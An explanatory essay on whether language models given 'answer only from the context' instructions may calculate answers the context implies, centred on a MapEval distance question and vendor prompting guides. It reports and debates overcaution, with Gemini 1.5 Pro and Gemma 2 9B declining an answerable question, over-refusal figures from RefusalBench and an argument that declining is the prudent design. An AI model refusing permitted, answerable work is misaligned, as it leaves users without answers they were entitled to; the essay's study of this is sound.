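# Whether language models decline to calculate when told to use only the supplied context

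## A distance question that two models declined

A language model can answer from the large but uneven set of facts it learned in training, or from the context, which is the documents or data that a user or developer supplies in the prompt. Many developers add a grounding instruction, a sentence that tells the model to answer only from the context and to use no outside knowledge, meaning anything it learned in training that the context does not contain. Under such an instruction, some models decline questions whose answer does not appear in the context but can be calculated from it.

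*MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 700 multiple-choice questions about places, routes and trips. In its text version, the model receives a passage of Google Maps data with each question. One question printed in the paper asks for the straight-line distance between the Eiffel Tower in Paris and Mont Saint-Michel in Normandy, with options of 230, 250, 280 and 310 km. The passage gives only an address and coordinates for each place (48.8584, 2.2945 for the Eiffel Tower and 48.6361, -1.5115 for Mont Saint-Michel). The prompt requires an answer "strictly based on the given context, without using any external knowledge or assumptions".

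Four models from 2024 replied to the question. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the haversine formula, which calculates the shortest distance between two points on a sphere from their latitudes and longitudes. It reported a result of 284 km and chose 280 as the closest option. OpenAI's GPT-4o also gave 280 km but showed no working, so it is unclear whether it calculated the figure, recalled it or picked a likely option. The other two, both from Google, declined.

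The two models gave different reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro replied that it could not calculate the distance without external knowledge or tools, because the calculation "requires geographic data and mathematical formulas". This reason is mainly about what it was permitted to use, although the mention of tools also concerns ability. It is also partly mistaken, since most of the geographic data needed was in the prompt. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, acknowledged that the coordinates were there and that a distance formula would turn them into an answer, but gave inability as its reason for declining: "I can't perform calculations."

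The prompt was awkward to obey because it required a choice from 1 to 4 and offered no option for "unanswerable", so a model could decline only by ignoring the answer format. The sample exchange illustrating that format also relied on outside knowledge, a few lines above the sentence forbidding it. It gave Paris as the capital of France without supplying any context.

### Working out the distance

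On the reference site Movable Type the haversine formula runs to three lines, where φ stands for latitude, λ for longitude, Δ for the difference between the two points and R for the Earth's radius:

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

c = 2 · atan2(√a, √(1−a))

d = R · c

c is the angle between the two places, measured at the centre of the Earth, and atan2 is a version of the inverse tangent. Multiplying c by the Earth's radius gives the distance, d. The calculation below uses the coordinates from the MapEval question.

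| Step | Working | From the context | From outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | Δφ = −0.2223°, Δλ = −3.8060° | All four coordinates | The convention that latitude comes first and a minus sign on longitude means west |
| Radians | Δφ = −0.003880, Δλ = −0.066427 | Nothing new | 1° = π/180 radians |
| a | 0.00000376 + 0.65792 × 0.66084 × 0.00110274 = 0.00048321 | The two latitudes, for the cosines | The haversine formula |
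| c | 0.043968 radians | Nothing new | The same formula |
| d | 6,371 km × 0.043968 = 280.1 km | Nothing new | The Earth's mean radius, 6,371 km |

The context supplies four numbers, and the model must supply the formula, the conversion to radians and the Earth's radius. The formula and the conversion are mathematics and hold for any sphere, but the radius is a measured fact about this planet. Anyone who thinks a grounding instruction forbids outside facts but permits calculation has to decide whether the model may use the radius.

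The exact radius makes little difference here. The Earth's radius varies from about 6,357 km at the poles to 6,378 km at the equator, which changes the result only from 279.5 to 280.4 km. Any radius from roughly 6,030 to 6,710 km would still leave 280 as the nearest option. According to Movable Type, treating the Earth as a sphere generally introduces an error below 0.3%, which is less than a kilometre here. The loose phrase "straight-line" doesn't affect the answer either, because a literal straight line through the ground would be only about 23 metres shorter.

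Claude's 284 km, however, is nearly 4 km too high, which is more than the spherical approximation can explain, so the model must have made an arithmetic error. The options were far enough apart that the error did not affect its choice. Such an error is hardly surprising, since Claude answered only about half of MapEval's straight-line questions correctly, although that was the highest score of any model tested.

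### Stated answers and derivable answers

The question had a derivable answer, one that the context does not contain but that follows from it by calculation or inference. It would have had a stated answer, one written out in the context, if the context had included a line giving the distance as 280 km. Dihan and colleagues plainly regarded a derivable answer as sufficient, since they took their correct answers from the same context that the models received.

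Derivable answers vary widely in how much calculation they need. Another MapEval question gives the coordinates of a museum and a railway station in Helsinki and asks for the direction of one from the other. A model can answer it by comparing two pairs of numbers, with some allowance for the way lines of longitude converge towards the pole. It needs no radius and hardly any formula. The grounding instruction was the same, and none of the four printed replies was a refusal, although three gave north when the correct answer was west. So the instruction did not stop models from working with coordinates altogether.

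Models can also decline questions that require inference but no arithmetic. Dihan and colleagues describe a context that lists a place as serving dinner, lunch and vegetarian food. When asked whether it serves breakfast, many models reply that the context does not contain enough information, while the researchers think a human would deduce that the place does not serve it. This is a weaker example than the distance question because the deduction assumes that the list of meals is complete, whereas the coordinates of two points and the radius determine the distance between them.

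### Why developers restrict models to the context

Grounding instructions are most typical of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's prompt, along with the question and directions for using them. The retrieved material can also be facts from a database. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) studied systems that retrieve such facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and write them out as text in the prompt. He describes the direction to "answer using only the provided facts" as common in both research and production, and contrasts it with a permissive prompt that lets the model combine the facts with its own knowledge.

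Developers impose the restriction mainly because language models hallucinate, meaning that a model that lacks a fact may invent a plausible one. Readers cannot easily tell the difference. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, suggests restricting the model to the documents provided and explicitly allowing it to reply "I don't know". The guide also recommends having the model support each claim with a quotation, so that a person can check the answer against the source. A calculated distance fits poorly with this advice because the source has no sentence to quote for it.

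The restriction has a drawback. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026), a survey of systems that combine search with reasoning, uses the term "hard grounding" for designs that require a system to support, cite or revise each claim, or else withhold it. These designs make answers easier to audit, but the system may answer fewer questions when the search fails or when an automated check misjudges whether the evidence supports a claim.

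Developers word these instructions differently, and the differences bear on whether a model may calculate. One prompt in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tells the model to use only the information in the context and to reply "I don't know" if the answer is not in it. That wording does not settle whether 280 km is "in" two pairs of coordinates. Oracle's *How can I best reduce the risk of my agent showing hallucinations?* advises telling the model not to "add or infer information beyond what's provided", which leaves much less room for calculation. MapEval's prompt bars external knowledge and assumptions but does not mention inference.

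### Abstention and its two errors

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines the term as the refusal to answer a query. Models usually abstain with a phrase such as "I don't know" or "I can't say", two examples from *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions. Abstention can also be partial, as when a model disclaims knowledge and then guesses.

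Wen and colleagues describe the decision whether to answer as a rule with three inputs, each scored from 0 to 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the query and reply accord with human values. If any input is 0, the system abstains. If all are 1, it answers. Otherwise, the designer chooses how to combine them. Human values play no part in a question about the Eiffel Tower, but the other two inputs separate the MapEval refusals fairly well. Gemini's reply amounts to a low score for answerability, given what the prompt allowed. According to Gemma's reply, there is a way to find the answer but the model can't carry it out, which amounts to a low score for confidence. A clearer instruction might therefore fix Gemini's refusal but not Gemma's.

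Over-abstention, which some papers call false refusal or over-refusal, is declining a question that the context allows the model to answer. Missed abstention is the opposite error, answering a question when the context doesn't allow it.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The context allows an answer | Right or wrong answer | Over-abstention |
| The context does not allow an answer | Missed abstention | Correct abstention |

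MapEval also includes a question that several models answered when they should have declined. A user wants a coffee shop on the left side of the drive from Petaling Jaya to Kuala Lumpur, but the context lists routes and cafés without recording which side of the road any café is on. This time the options did include "unanswerable". Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly declined, citing the missing detail, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B each recommended a café. The pattern held across the 20 unanswerable questions in the text version of the test, where Gemini got 17 right, Claude and GPT-4o got 8 each, and Gemma got 6. Gemini's readiness to decline, which hurt its performance on the distance question, helped it here. Gemma's refusal to answer the distance question, which had a derivable answer, is harder to explain as caution because it usually answered the unanswerable questions.

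Developers who write grounding instructions tend to worry about models answering when they should abstain. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), which tests how models follow instructions when retrieval goes badly, fails a model that guesses, from the context or its own knowledge, when the answer is absent. It accepts any wording that conveys inability to answer. Over-abstention is not rare either. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that some models refused more than 60% of answerable questions.

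The correct box in the table for the two distance refusals depends on what it means for a context to "allow" an answer, which this example cannot settle. It is one printed question, put to models that their makers have since replaced, and it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often. Dihan and colleagues did not test other wordings of the prompt, so the example also does not establish that the grounding instruction caused the refusals.

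There are three views of what the two models did. On the strict reading, a grounding instruction allows only answers stated in the context, so a model that declines to calculate is obeying it. On the deductive reading, the instruction bars outside facts but allows calculation and inference from the context, so a model that declines has misread it. The third view is that declining is prudent whatever the instruction means, because the calculation may go wrong and a wrong distance can do more harm than none.

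## The case for declining: the instruction allows only what the text states

On the strict reading, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right to decline the distance question, because the Google Maps passage it received did not state a distance. Some developers want this behaviour, and at least one large vendor has published a prompt that requires it.

Google Cloud's prompting guide for Gemini 3, a later model family than the one in the MapEval example, includes a template for a "strictly grounded assistant". Under this template, the model must use only facts "directly mentioned" in the context, without drawing on its own knowledge or common sense, and must "not assume or infer from the provided facts". It must report the facts exactly as they appear and treat anything else as "completely untruthful". If the context does not explicitly contain the exact answer, the model must reply that the information is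 not available. A model that calculated 280 km from four coordinates would violate these instructions even if its arithmetic were correct.

Google Cloud offers the template for cases where a developer supplies a context that contradicts the real world, such as one in which crabs are fictional, and the model may fall back on what it learned in training. A ban on inference makes sense in these cases, because inference often needs premises that the context leaves out, and the model will tend to fill them in from the real world. The distance calculation needs one such premise, the planet's radius. If the coordinates belonged to a game set on an invented planet with half the Earth's radius, a model that used the Earth's radius would report twice the true distance.

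Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a more general guide, has a milder example. A user asks about a router whose light is yellow and blinking slowly. The prompt supplies a troubleshooting text and the instruction "Respond with only the text provided." The sample reply copies the relevant entry word for word. Choosing that entry still took a small inference, since it describes the light as "slowly pulsing" and a different entry covers "fast blinking" yellow. A sensible strict reading therefore has to allow some inference. It can let the model reason about which sentence to report but not add a conclusion of its own.

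One research prompt seems to treat even simple arithmetic as outside material. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from supplied material, appears to list calendar arithmetic and the standard meanings of terms among the things the model may bring in from elsewhere. The allowance drops to "none when the user restricts the answer to the provided text". Taken literally, that would stop a model from counting the days between two dates in a contract.

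### OpenAI's two instructions

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, an April 2025 guide, gives developers two alternative instructions. The first tells the model to use only the documents in the context and, if it doesn't know the answer from them, to reply "I don't have the information needed to answer that", even if the user insists. The second makes the context the default source but lets the model add "other basic knowledge" when the question needs it and the model is confident of the answer.

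Neither instruction mentions calculation, but choosing the first over the second supports the strict reading. The second would have let the model use the Earth's radius, which is surely basic knowledge. OpenAI introduces the two instructions by explaining that a model sometimes needs its own knowledge to "connect concepts or make logical jumps", while at other times the developer wants it to use only the context. This groups logical jumps with outside knowledge, so a developer who chose the first instruction on OpenAI's advice might expect the model to avoid both.

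The same guide describes GPT-4.1 as following instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which were more likely to guess what a developer meant. OpenAI warns that prompts written for other models may not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 infers implicit rules less strongly. If the model does something unexpected, one firm and unambiguous sentence is almost always enough to correct it. On this view, the developer is responsible for saying that calculation is welcome, and a model that doesn't assume so is behaving as OpenAI described.

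However, a literal reading also counts against the strict one, because an instruction about which documents to use does not cover arithmetic. A model following it literally would have grounds for refusing to supply the Earth's radius, but not for refusing to subtract one number in the context from another.

### Whether the advice still stands

OpenAI still hosted the GPT-4.1 guide in September 2026, but its guides for newer models differ. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* says the model interprets prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". It advises developers to keep words such as "only" and "never" for rules that must always hold, so a model should take "only" seriously when it comes from a developer who follows this advice. The guide also warns that missing evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". This partly supports the models in the MapEval study that declined to infer, from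 a list of other meals, that a place did not serve breakfast.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the current guide in December 2026, has no context-only instruction and does not mention literalness. It recommends letting the model state an assumption and continue, although this advice applies more to long tasks than to questions about a document.

Google's position is less clear. By December 2026 the old address of the Gemini 3 guide led to Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a page about installing software. In its general prompting guide for the renamed platform, Google Cloud tells developers to include instructions for handling missing data, but the guide does not contain the strict template. Google may still recommend the template for limited purposes, since Tabbit, a third-party site, listed it in September 2026 among Google's official tips for Gemini 3 Flash,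 under a heading that reserves it for "closed-book tasks".

In March 2026, Anthropic was still advising developers to restrict Claude to the provided documents and bar it from using its general knowledge. That advice did not mention inference, and outright bans on inference are harder to find than advice to keep a model to its context.

### Checking an answer against its source

Readers can check a quoted figure at a glance, which is a better argument for the strict reading than any vendor's wording. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* describes a service that can return, along with its answer, each claim, a pointer to the passage that supports it, and the passage itself, "quoted verbatim" from the source. If the passage stated a distance of 280 km, the reader would only have to compare that number with the one in the answer.

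If the service calculated a distance of 280 km, it could at best cite two pairs of coordinates. The reader would have to work through the haversine formula to check that the answer followed from them, and few would. Naming the method does not help much, since nobody would spot Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error of nearly 4 km by looking at the coordinates.

Anthropic goes further in its advice on supporting quotations. In an example about drafting a press release, the model removes any claim it cannot support with a quotation and leaves empty brackets in its place. A developer could accept quoted coordinates as support for a calculated distance, but the quotation would not show that the distance was correct.

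The difficulty of checking matters most when a wrong figure looks right. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the reports companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In one example, an early answer split a 2023 total into shares of 60.7%, 36.8% and 2.5%. These did not match the amounts the answer cited, and the corrected shares were 64.3%, 30.8% and 4.9%. Both sets add up to 100%, so an analyst would have had to redo the division to notice the error. It occurred even though the system's prompt already required explicit denominators and formulas.

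Ma and colleagues let the system keep calculating and added an instruction to recompute the shares whenever a draft conflicts with the cited amounts. Their example is a good reason to distrust an unchecked derived figure, but it does not show that declining to calculate is the best remedy.

### An exact date that the letter does not give

A derived answer can also mislead when the arithmetic is correct, because it may rest on an unstated assumption. Google Cloud's *Document question answering* includes an exchange about a letter concerning a company's certificate of incorporation. The user asks for the exact date of revocation and the model's logic. The letter is dated 19 June 2023 and gives the time of revocation as "after 60 days from the date of this notice". Gemini 2.5 Pro counts forward 60 days and answers 18 August 2023.

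The count is right, but the quoted phrase does not fix an exact date. If the 60 days end on 18 August, then revocation "after" them comes on 19 August at the earliest, and the authority may act later. Suppose someone wants to know whether the company still held its certificate when it signed a contract on 18 August. The model's answer implies that it did not, but the more natural reading of the letter is that it did. A rule that counted the day of the notice as day one would move the earliest date back to 18 August. The model's answer therefore depends on an unstated choice between counting rules.

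A model that follows the strict reading would quote the phrase, give the date of the letter and leave the counting to the reader or a lawyer. This is more useful than replying only "not available". For the distance question, the model would report the two pairs of coordinates and add that the passage gives no distance. Google's strict template leaves little room for such replies because it requires the model to state that the information is unavailable.

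The revocation example is limited evidence for declining, because the printed prompt contained no grounding instruction, so the model was free to calculate, and it showed enough working for a careful reader to find the gap. A model can also address such gaps without refusing. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025), written for OpenAI, suggests that in legal and financial work the model should reread its answer for unstated assumptions and for numbers not grounded in the context, then qualify them and state the assumptions. "18 August, if the authority acts on the sixtieth day" would have been a fair answer.

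### Reasons the model cannot see

Developers also know things about their own systems that a prompt may not mention. Singh and Okcular give an example in which the model extracts details from documents into fixed fields, including a party's name, the jurisdiction and the effective date. If the source lacks an optional detail, the model must leave that field empty "rather than guessing". A calculated date isn't quite a guess, but anyone who used the record later couldn't tell it from a date stated in the contract, whereas an empty field at least prompts someone to look for the date.

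There could be other reasons for such an instruction. A travel company might have its own mapping service for road distances and not want its assistant to offer straight-line ones. A lender might be legally answerable for every figure it gives customers and want the model to repeat only those its staff have approved. Someone testing a set of documents might want to know what they omit, and a model that calculated the missing figures would hide the omissions.

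This argument could excuse almost any refusal, and a developer may equally have unseen reasons for wanting an answer. The argument matters only where the prompt's wording already suggests a restriction, and then it is a reason not to dismiss that wording.

### Whether developers mean to ban arithmetic

One objection is that few developers intend to ban arithmetic. They write grounding instructions to stop a model from inventing facts, and most would probably be annoyed if it refused to add two numbers. This is a plausible guess about their intentions.

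A defender of the strict reading can argue that a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than an unwanted calculation. The developer can see a refusal and fix it by adding a sentence to the prompt, whereas an unwanted calculation looks like any other answer and may go unnoticed for months. This is a fair point about testing before release, but it is less convincing afterwards, when the person who meets the refusal is usually a user who can't edit the prompt and may conclude that the answer does not exist.

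The strength of the reply depends on the prompt. It is weak when the developer has explicitly banned inference. Some doubt remains even then, because Google Cloud warns that a blanket "do not infer" can stop a model from doing basic arithmetic. The strict template removes most of that doubt by also requiring that the exact answer appear in the context.

| Instruction | What it rules out | Case for declining the distance question |
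|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's strict template | Outside knowledge, inference and any answer the context does not spell out | Very strong |
| Oracle's advice | Adding or inferring anything beyond the context | Strong |
| OpenAI's context-only instruction | Any source other than the documents in the context | Weaker; rests on the formula and the radius |
| MapEval's prompt | External knowledge and assumptions | Weaker; rests on the formula and the radius |
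| OpenAI's context-plus-knowledge instruction | Basic knowledge only when the model is not confident | None, if the model can do the calculation |

When a prompt bars only outside knowledge, the strict reading relies on the fact that the context contains neither the haversine formula nor the Earth's radius. But a model also needs learned knowledge to recognise a pair of numbers as coordinates, or to read English at all, and no developer means to forbid that. The strict reading therefore needs a reason to allow that knowledge but exclude the formula. The best available reason is that knowing how to read a passage only recovers what it states, while the formula and the radius together produce something it does not state. This distinction is coherent, but a prompt like MapEval's does not include it.

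The rest of MapEval's prompt forces a choice and includes a sample answer from outside knowledge, which also counts against a strict reading of the prompt's one restrictive sentence. Gemini's refusal fits one possible meaning of that sentence but is hard to reconcile with the whole prompt. The strict reading does not support Gemma 2 9B's refusal, because its stated reason was that it could not calculate.

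## The case for calculating: the instruction limits facts, not reasoning

On the deductive reading, Gemini 1.5 Pro should have calculated the distance. A grounding instruction restricts where a model gets its facts, and the passage gave the positions of the Eiffel Tower and Mont Saint-Michel. Those positions imply an angle of about 2.52 degrees between the two places, measured at the centre of the Earth, so a model can work out the angle without adding outside facts.

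This reading also fits the instruction's purpose, which is to stop a model from inventing facts. If a model recalled from training that the two places are 280 km apart, nobody could trace the figure to the passage, and the model would have broken the instruction even though the figure was right. If a model calculates 280 km, anyone with the coordinates can repeat the calculation. Readers can tell recall from calculation only if the model shows its working, which GPT-4o did not do.

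The case for calculating is strongest for simple arithmetic. A manager who tells an assistant to answer from the sales report, then asks how much more the shop took in May than in April, expects a subtraction. An assistant who replied that the report does not give the difference would seem obtuse. The case is weaker when a calculation needs a fact that the context lacks, as the distance calculation does.

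### Google's warning about "do not infer"

In its Gemini 3 guide, Google Cloud describes a failure to do arithmetic as an unwanted side effect of a badly worded prompt. If a developer adds a blanket ban on inferring or guessing, the model may give the ban too much weight and fail at basic logic or arithmetic, or fail to combine information from different parts of a document.

The guide's example of an ineffective prompt is "What was the profit? Do not infer." If a company's report gives revenue of $12 million and costs of $9 million but never mentions profit, a model that takes "Do not infer" literally cannot subtract one figure from the other to answer the question. Google Cloud recommends stating the deductive reading explicitly, by telling the model to "perform calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text" and adding a separate sentence that bars external information.

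The warning supports the deductive reading because Google Cloud regards the loss of arithmetic as a failure even under "do not infer", a much broader ban than the one in MapEval's prompt. If a model should subtract costs from revenue despite being told not to infer, it should surely do so when the developer has barred only outside knowledge. However, Google Cloud asks the developer to fix the problem by rewording the prompt, as a defender of the strict reading would also advise. It says the failure happens "in some cases" but gives no figures.

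The same guide includes the strict template, which tells the model not to infer. The two pieces of advice are compatible if developers use the template only in the unusual contexts it was written for. A developer who copied it into an assistant for company reports would run into the problem the guide describes a few paragraphs earlier.

Google Cloud's recommended wording lets the model answer the profit question but not the distance question, because it allows calculation but forbids external information, which includes the Earth's radius. A developer who wants distances from coordinates would have to add that the model may use standard formulas and physical constants.

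### Permission to calculate in research prompts

Some researchers explicitly permit calculation in their prompts. In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues forbid the model to use "any external knowledge or prior training", which is at least as firm as MapEval's wording. They also allow common-sense inference and basic mathematics that use only information in the context, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two rules.

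In the single-passage version of their test, the model is "permitted and expected" to reason in this way, while in the version with several passages it is only "permitted". A model that declined to add two numbers would clearly be disobeying the first prompt. Disobedience is slightly less clear under the second, although that prompt also makes answering the model's main task whenever a complete answer follows from the material.

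The printed examples show that the researchers accept comparisons as derivable answers, but they are weaker evidence about arithmetic. In one example, the context lists three students' scores as 85, 90 and 92, and the model has to conclude that all of them scored above 80. But the example of a total already includes the total, and the example of a conversion from kilograms to pounds already includes the weight in pounds.

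*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 7,500 questions about US company filings, sets more detailed rules for calculation. For questions about a single passage, calculations must use only data in the context, which excludes industry averages and competitors' figures. For questions that follow a company over several years, every number must have a clear source in the context, and the grader must check the inputs, the steps and the result.

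A demand that every number have a source would, taken literally, rule out calculated results, because they are not in the text. The instructions for writing the answers avoid this because they call for exact figures from the source as inputs and for each step of the calculation. A profit margin is acceptable if the filing gives both the profit and the revenue, but a distance calculated from an Earth radius of 6,371 km would not be, because the radius has no source in the context.

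Jiang and colleagues used these rules to check question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written for the benchmark, so the rules do not show how the 17 tested models behaved. Under the rubric for single passages, a refusal scores 1 out of 5 and an answer with significant factual errors scores 2. The lower score for refusals matters little here because the researchers kept only pairs rated correct, and a question whose reference answer is a refusal would be useless in their test. The same scoring would be alarming in a medical assistant.

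These permissions can also count against the deductive reading, because researchers would not need to state them if a ban on outside knowledge obviously left room for arithmetic. But people often state what they already take for granted, especially when a misunderstanding would spoil an experiment. Google Cloud's strict template also bans inference explicitly instead of relying on the words "only the facts". Since some prompts spell out the permission and others the ban, the bare instruction is probably ambiguous, and a model probably has to work out its meaning from the rest of the prompt and the prompt's likely purpose.

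### When a context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. The answer does not have to appear in the text or be true outside the context, and nobody needs to know the correct answer beforehand.

The definition allows a model to combine facts in up to four steps but not to invent a connection between them. A context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Bob's birthplace then follows by ordinary deduction, although no sentence in the context states it.

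To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues had a language model judge whether each context was sufficient. They prompted it to list any calculations the question needed and work through them step by step. In the prompt's worked example, the question is when the publisher of a railway safety booklet ceased to exist. The context identifies the publisher as the British Railways Board and elsewhere gives the board's years of operation as 1963 to 2001, so it is sufficient and the answer is 2001.

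The best judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that declined the distance question. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The researchers also tried checking whether the correct answer appeared in the context, which is close to what the strict reading requires. This check missed about a quarter of the contexts that people had judged sufficient. Some of those misses may come from differences in wording, such as two ways of writing a date, rather than from answers that had to be derived. Even so, searching for a stated answer is a poor way to tell whether a text can answer a question.

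The researchers then used the human labels to examine how models answered the 115 questions. The figures below are percentages of the 63 questions with sufficient context and of the 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
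| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

The models here did not often decline questions they could have answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined one of 63, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious, declined seven. Answering when they should have declined was a much bigger problem, since Gemini gave wrong answers to 21 of the 52 questions it should have declined. However, the sample is small and comes from general question-answering tests in which few questions need arithmetic.

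A larger experiment gives better evidence that models combine facts when told to answer solely from the search results supplied. Each question in one set, from a test called MuSiQue, combines two to four simple questions, so the answer usually depends on several passages. When the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each answered 83.4% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.0% and Gemma 2 27B 23.3%. The instruction plainly did not restrict the three stronger models to repeating sentences from the search results.

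Those scores probably include some answers that the models already knew. On MuSiQue questions with insufficient context, Gemini still answered 49.5% correctly and GPT-4o 61.4%. Joren and colleagues attribute these correct answers partly to learned knowledge and partly to lucky guesses, errors by the judge and reasoning that went beyond what the judge allowed. In one case, the question was how many cyclists had won all three of the main women's stage races in the same year. The answer required matching lists of races with lists of winners, year by year. The judge called the context insufficient, but a model got the count right.

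This definition and the deductive reading differ on the cyclist question. A conclusion that takes ten steps follows logically from the context as surely as one that takes two. The four-step limit makes sense as a guess about what models in 2024 could manage, but it is irrelevant to what a grounding instruction allows.

### Reading an instruction for its purpose

In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks a model to respect both the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of its instructions. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file because the assistant misunderstood the task. The assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when necessary.

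The instruction bars external knowledge and assumptions, which in the distance question could include the Earth's radius and the treatment of the Earth as a sphere. But its likely purpose was to make models use the supplied map data instead of remembered geography. A model can infer this because the question gives coordinates and requires a choice among four distances, so the author evidently expected a number. Calculating the distance serves that purpose, and the author could easily undo any harm from a wrong guess about the intent.

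The same principle limits what the model may do. OpenAI gives a developer's instructions more authority than a user's, so the model may not ignore a developer's real ban on calculation just because a user wants a number. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritise the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. OpenAI accepts that some developers will impose overly restrictive rules, and trusts competition to discourage them. Under Google Cloud's strict template, both the letter and the spirit favour declining.

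In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic similarly wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Declining to subtract because the developer barred outside knowledge also seems too literal. Reporting the driving distance from memory would be too liberal, because it would ignore the restriction.

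Neither company's document applies to Gemini or Gemma, the models that declined, and both documents appeared after the MapEval replies. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. The documents are therefore better evidence of what two developers consider good behaviour than of how any model behaves.

### What a calculation needs from outside the context

Separating reasoning from outside facts is easy for subtraction and becomes harder as calculations need more than the numbers in the text.

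| Operation | Example | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A filing names nine directors, so the board has nine members | The assumption that the list is complete |
| Subtraction | Stock falls from 840 units to 610, a drop of 230 | Arithmetic |
| Percentage | The same drop is 27.4% | Arithmetic, and the convention of dividing by the earlier figure |
| Unit conversion | A 2 kg parcel weighs 4.4 pounds | The definition of a pound as 0.45359237 kg |
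| Profit margin | Revenue of $12 million and costs of $9 million give a margin of 25% | The definition of profit margin as profit divided by revenue |
| Haversine distance | Two pairs of coordinates give 280 km | The formula, the conversion to radians and the Earth's radius |

Even counting, seemingly the safest of these operations, can give a wrong answer without any error in arithmetic. If the filing says that the directors "include" nine people, the board may be larger. The model needs evidence in the text that the list is complete, just as it would before concluding from a list of meals that a restaurant serves no breakfast.

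Subtraction and percentages need no further facts about the company. The rules of arithmetic are the same for every document, so a model that applies them adds nothing a reader would need to look up. The percentage does depend on a convention about which figure to divide by, because 230 is 27.4% of the earlier stock but 37.7% of the later stock. Almost everyone would use the earlier figure when asked how far stock fell.

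Converting kilograms to pounds requires a number that the context does not contain, but that number is fixed by international agreement, so it cannot be out of date or conflict with anything on the parcel's label. Converting dollars to euros takes equally easy multiplication, but the exchange rate changes from day to day, so a model that supplied a remembered rate would be adding the sort of fact that the instruction excludes.

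A definition can also be ambiguous, as with profit margin. Suppose a company's filing reports revenue of $12 million, production costs of $7 million, other operating costs of $2 million, and interest and tax of $1 million. Its gross margin is 41.7%, its operating margin 25% and its net margin 16.7%, so a question about "the margin" has three answers that can be calculated from the filing. The model should say which one it has calculated. If the filing defines the term, the model should use that definition.

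The haversine distance is the only example in the table that needs a measured fact about the world, the Earth's radius. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its need for "mathematical formulas" as part of its reason for declining. On the deductive reading, this was a mistake, because a formula is a method of reasoning, like long division but less familiar, and only the need for the radius could justify a refusal.

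### How much the Earth's radius matters

A model needs some value for the radius before it can answer in kilometres, but in this question almost any sensible value will do. The neighbouring options were 250 and 310 km, so a model will choose 280 as long as its result falls between 265 and 295 km. Dividing those limits by the angle between the two places, 0.043968 radians, gives a range for the radius:

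265 ÷ 0.043968 ≈ 6,030 km

295 ÷ 0.043968 ≈ 6,710 km

A model would pick the wrong option only if the mean radius it recalled was off by more than 5%, so the choice depends almost entirely on the coordinates.

This is a good reason to allow the calculation, but the Earth's radius is still an outside fact, and a developer who meant "no outside facts whatsoever" has forbidden using it. The model could then report an angle of 2.52 degrees, which would follow the instruction but be of no use to most travellers. For most purposes, a better reply is "about 280 km, taking the Earth's mean radius as 6,371 km", which gives the user the distance and shows the developer the one fact that came from outside the context.

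Joren and colleagues also allow some outside knowledge. They say the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, they count it as sufficient, since nobody can take a train from Texas to France. That conclusion depends on knowing that Marseille is in France, which the context does not mention. Most people would accept the inference, and supplying the Earth's radius does not obviously add more outside knowledge.

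Elsewhere, though, they say that a context may be insufficient if it lacks specialised knowledge that the question requires. The haversine formula might count as specialised knowledge, since far fewer people know it than know roughly how big the Earth is. The definition sets no boundary between general and specialised knowledge. For a model that has learned the formula, it seems more useful to ask whether the missing input is a disputed or changeable fact, and how much it could alter the answer, than to ask how widely known it is.

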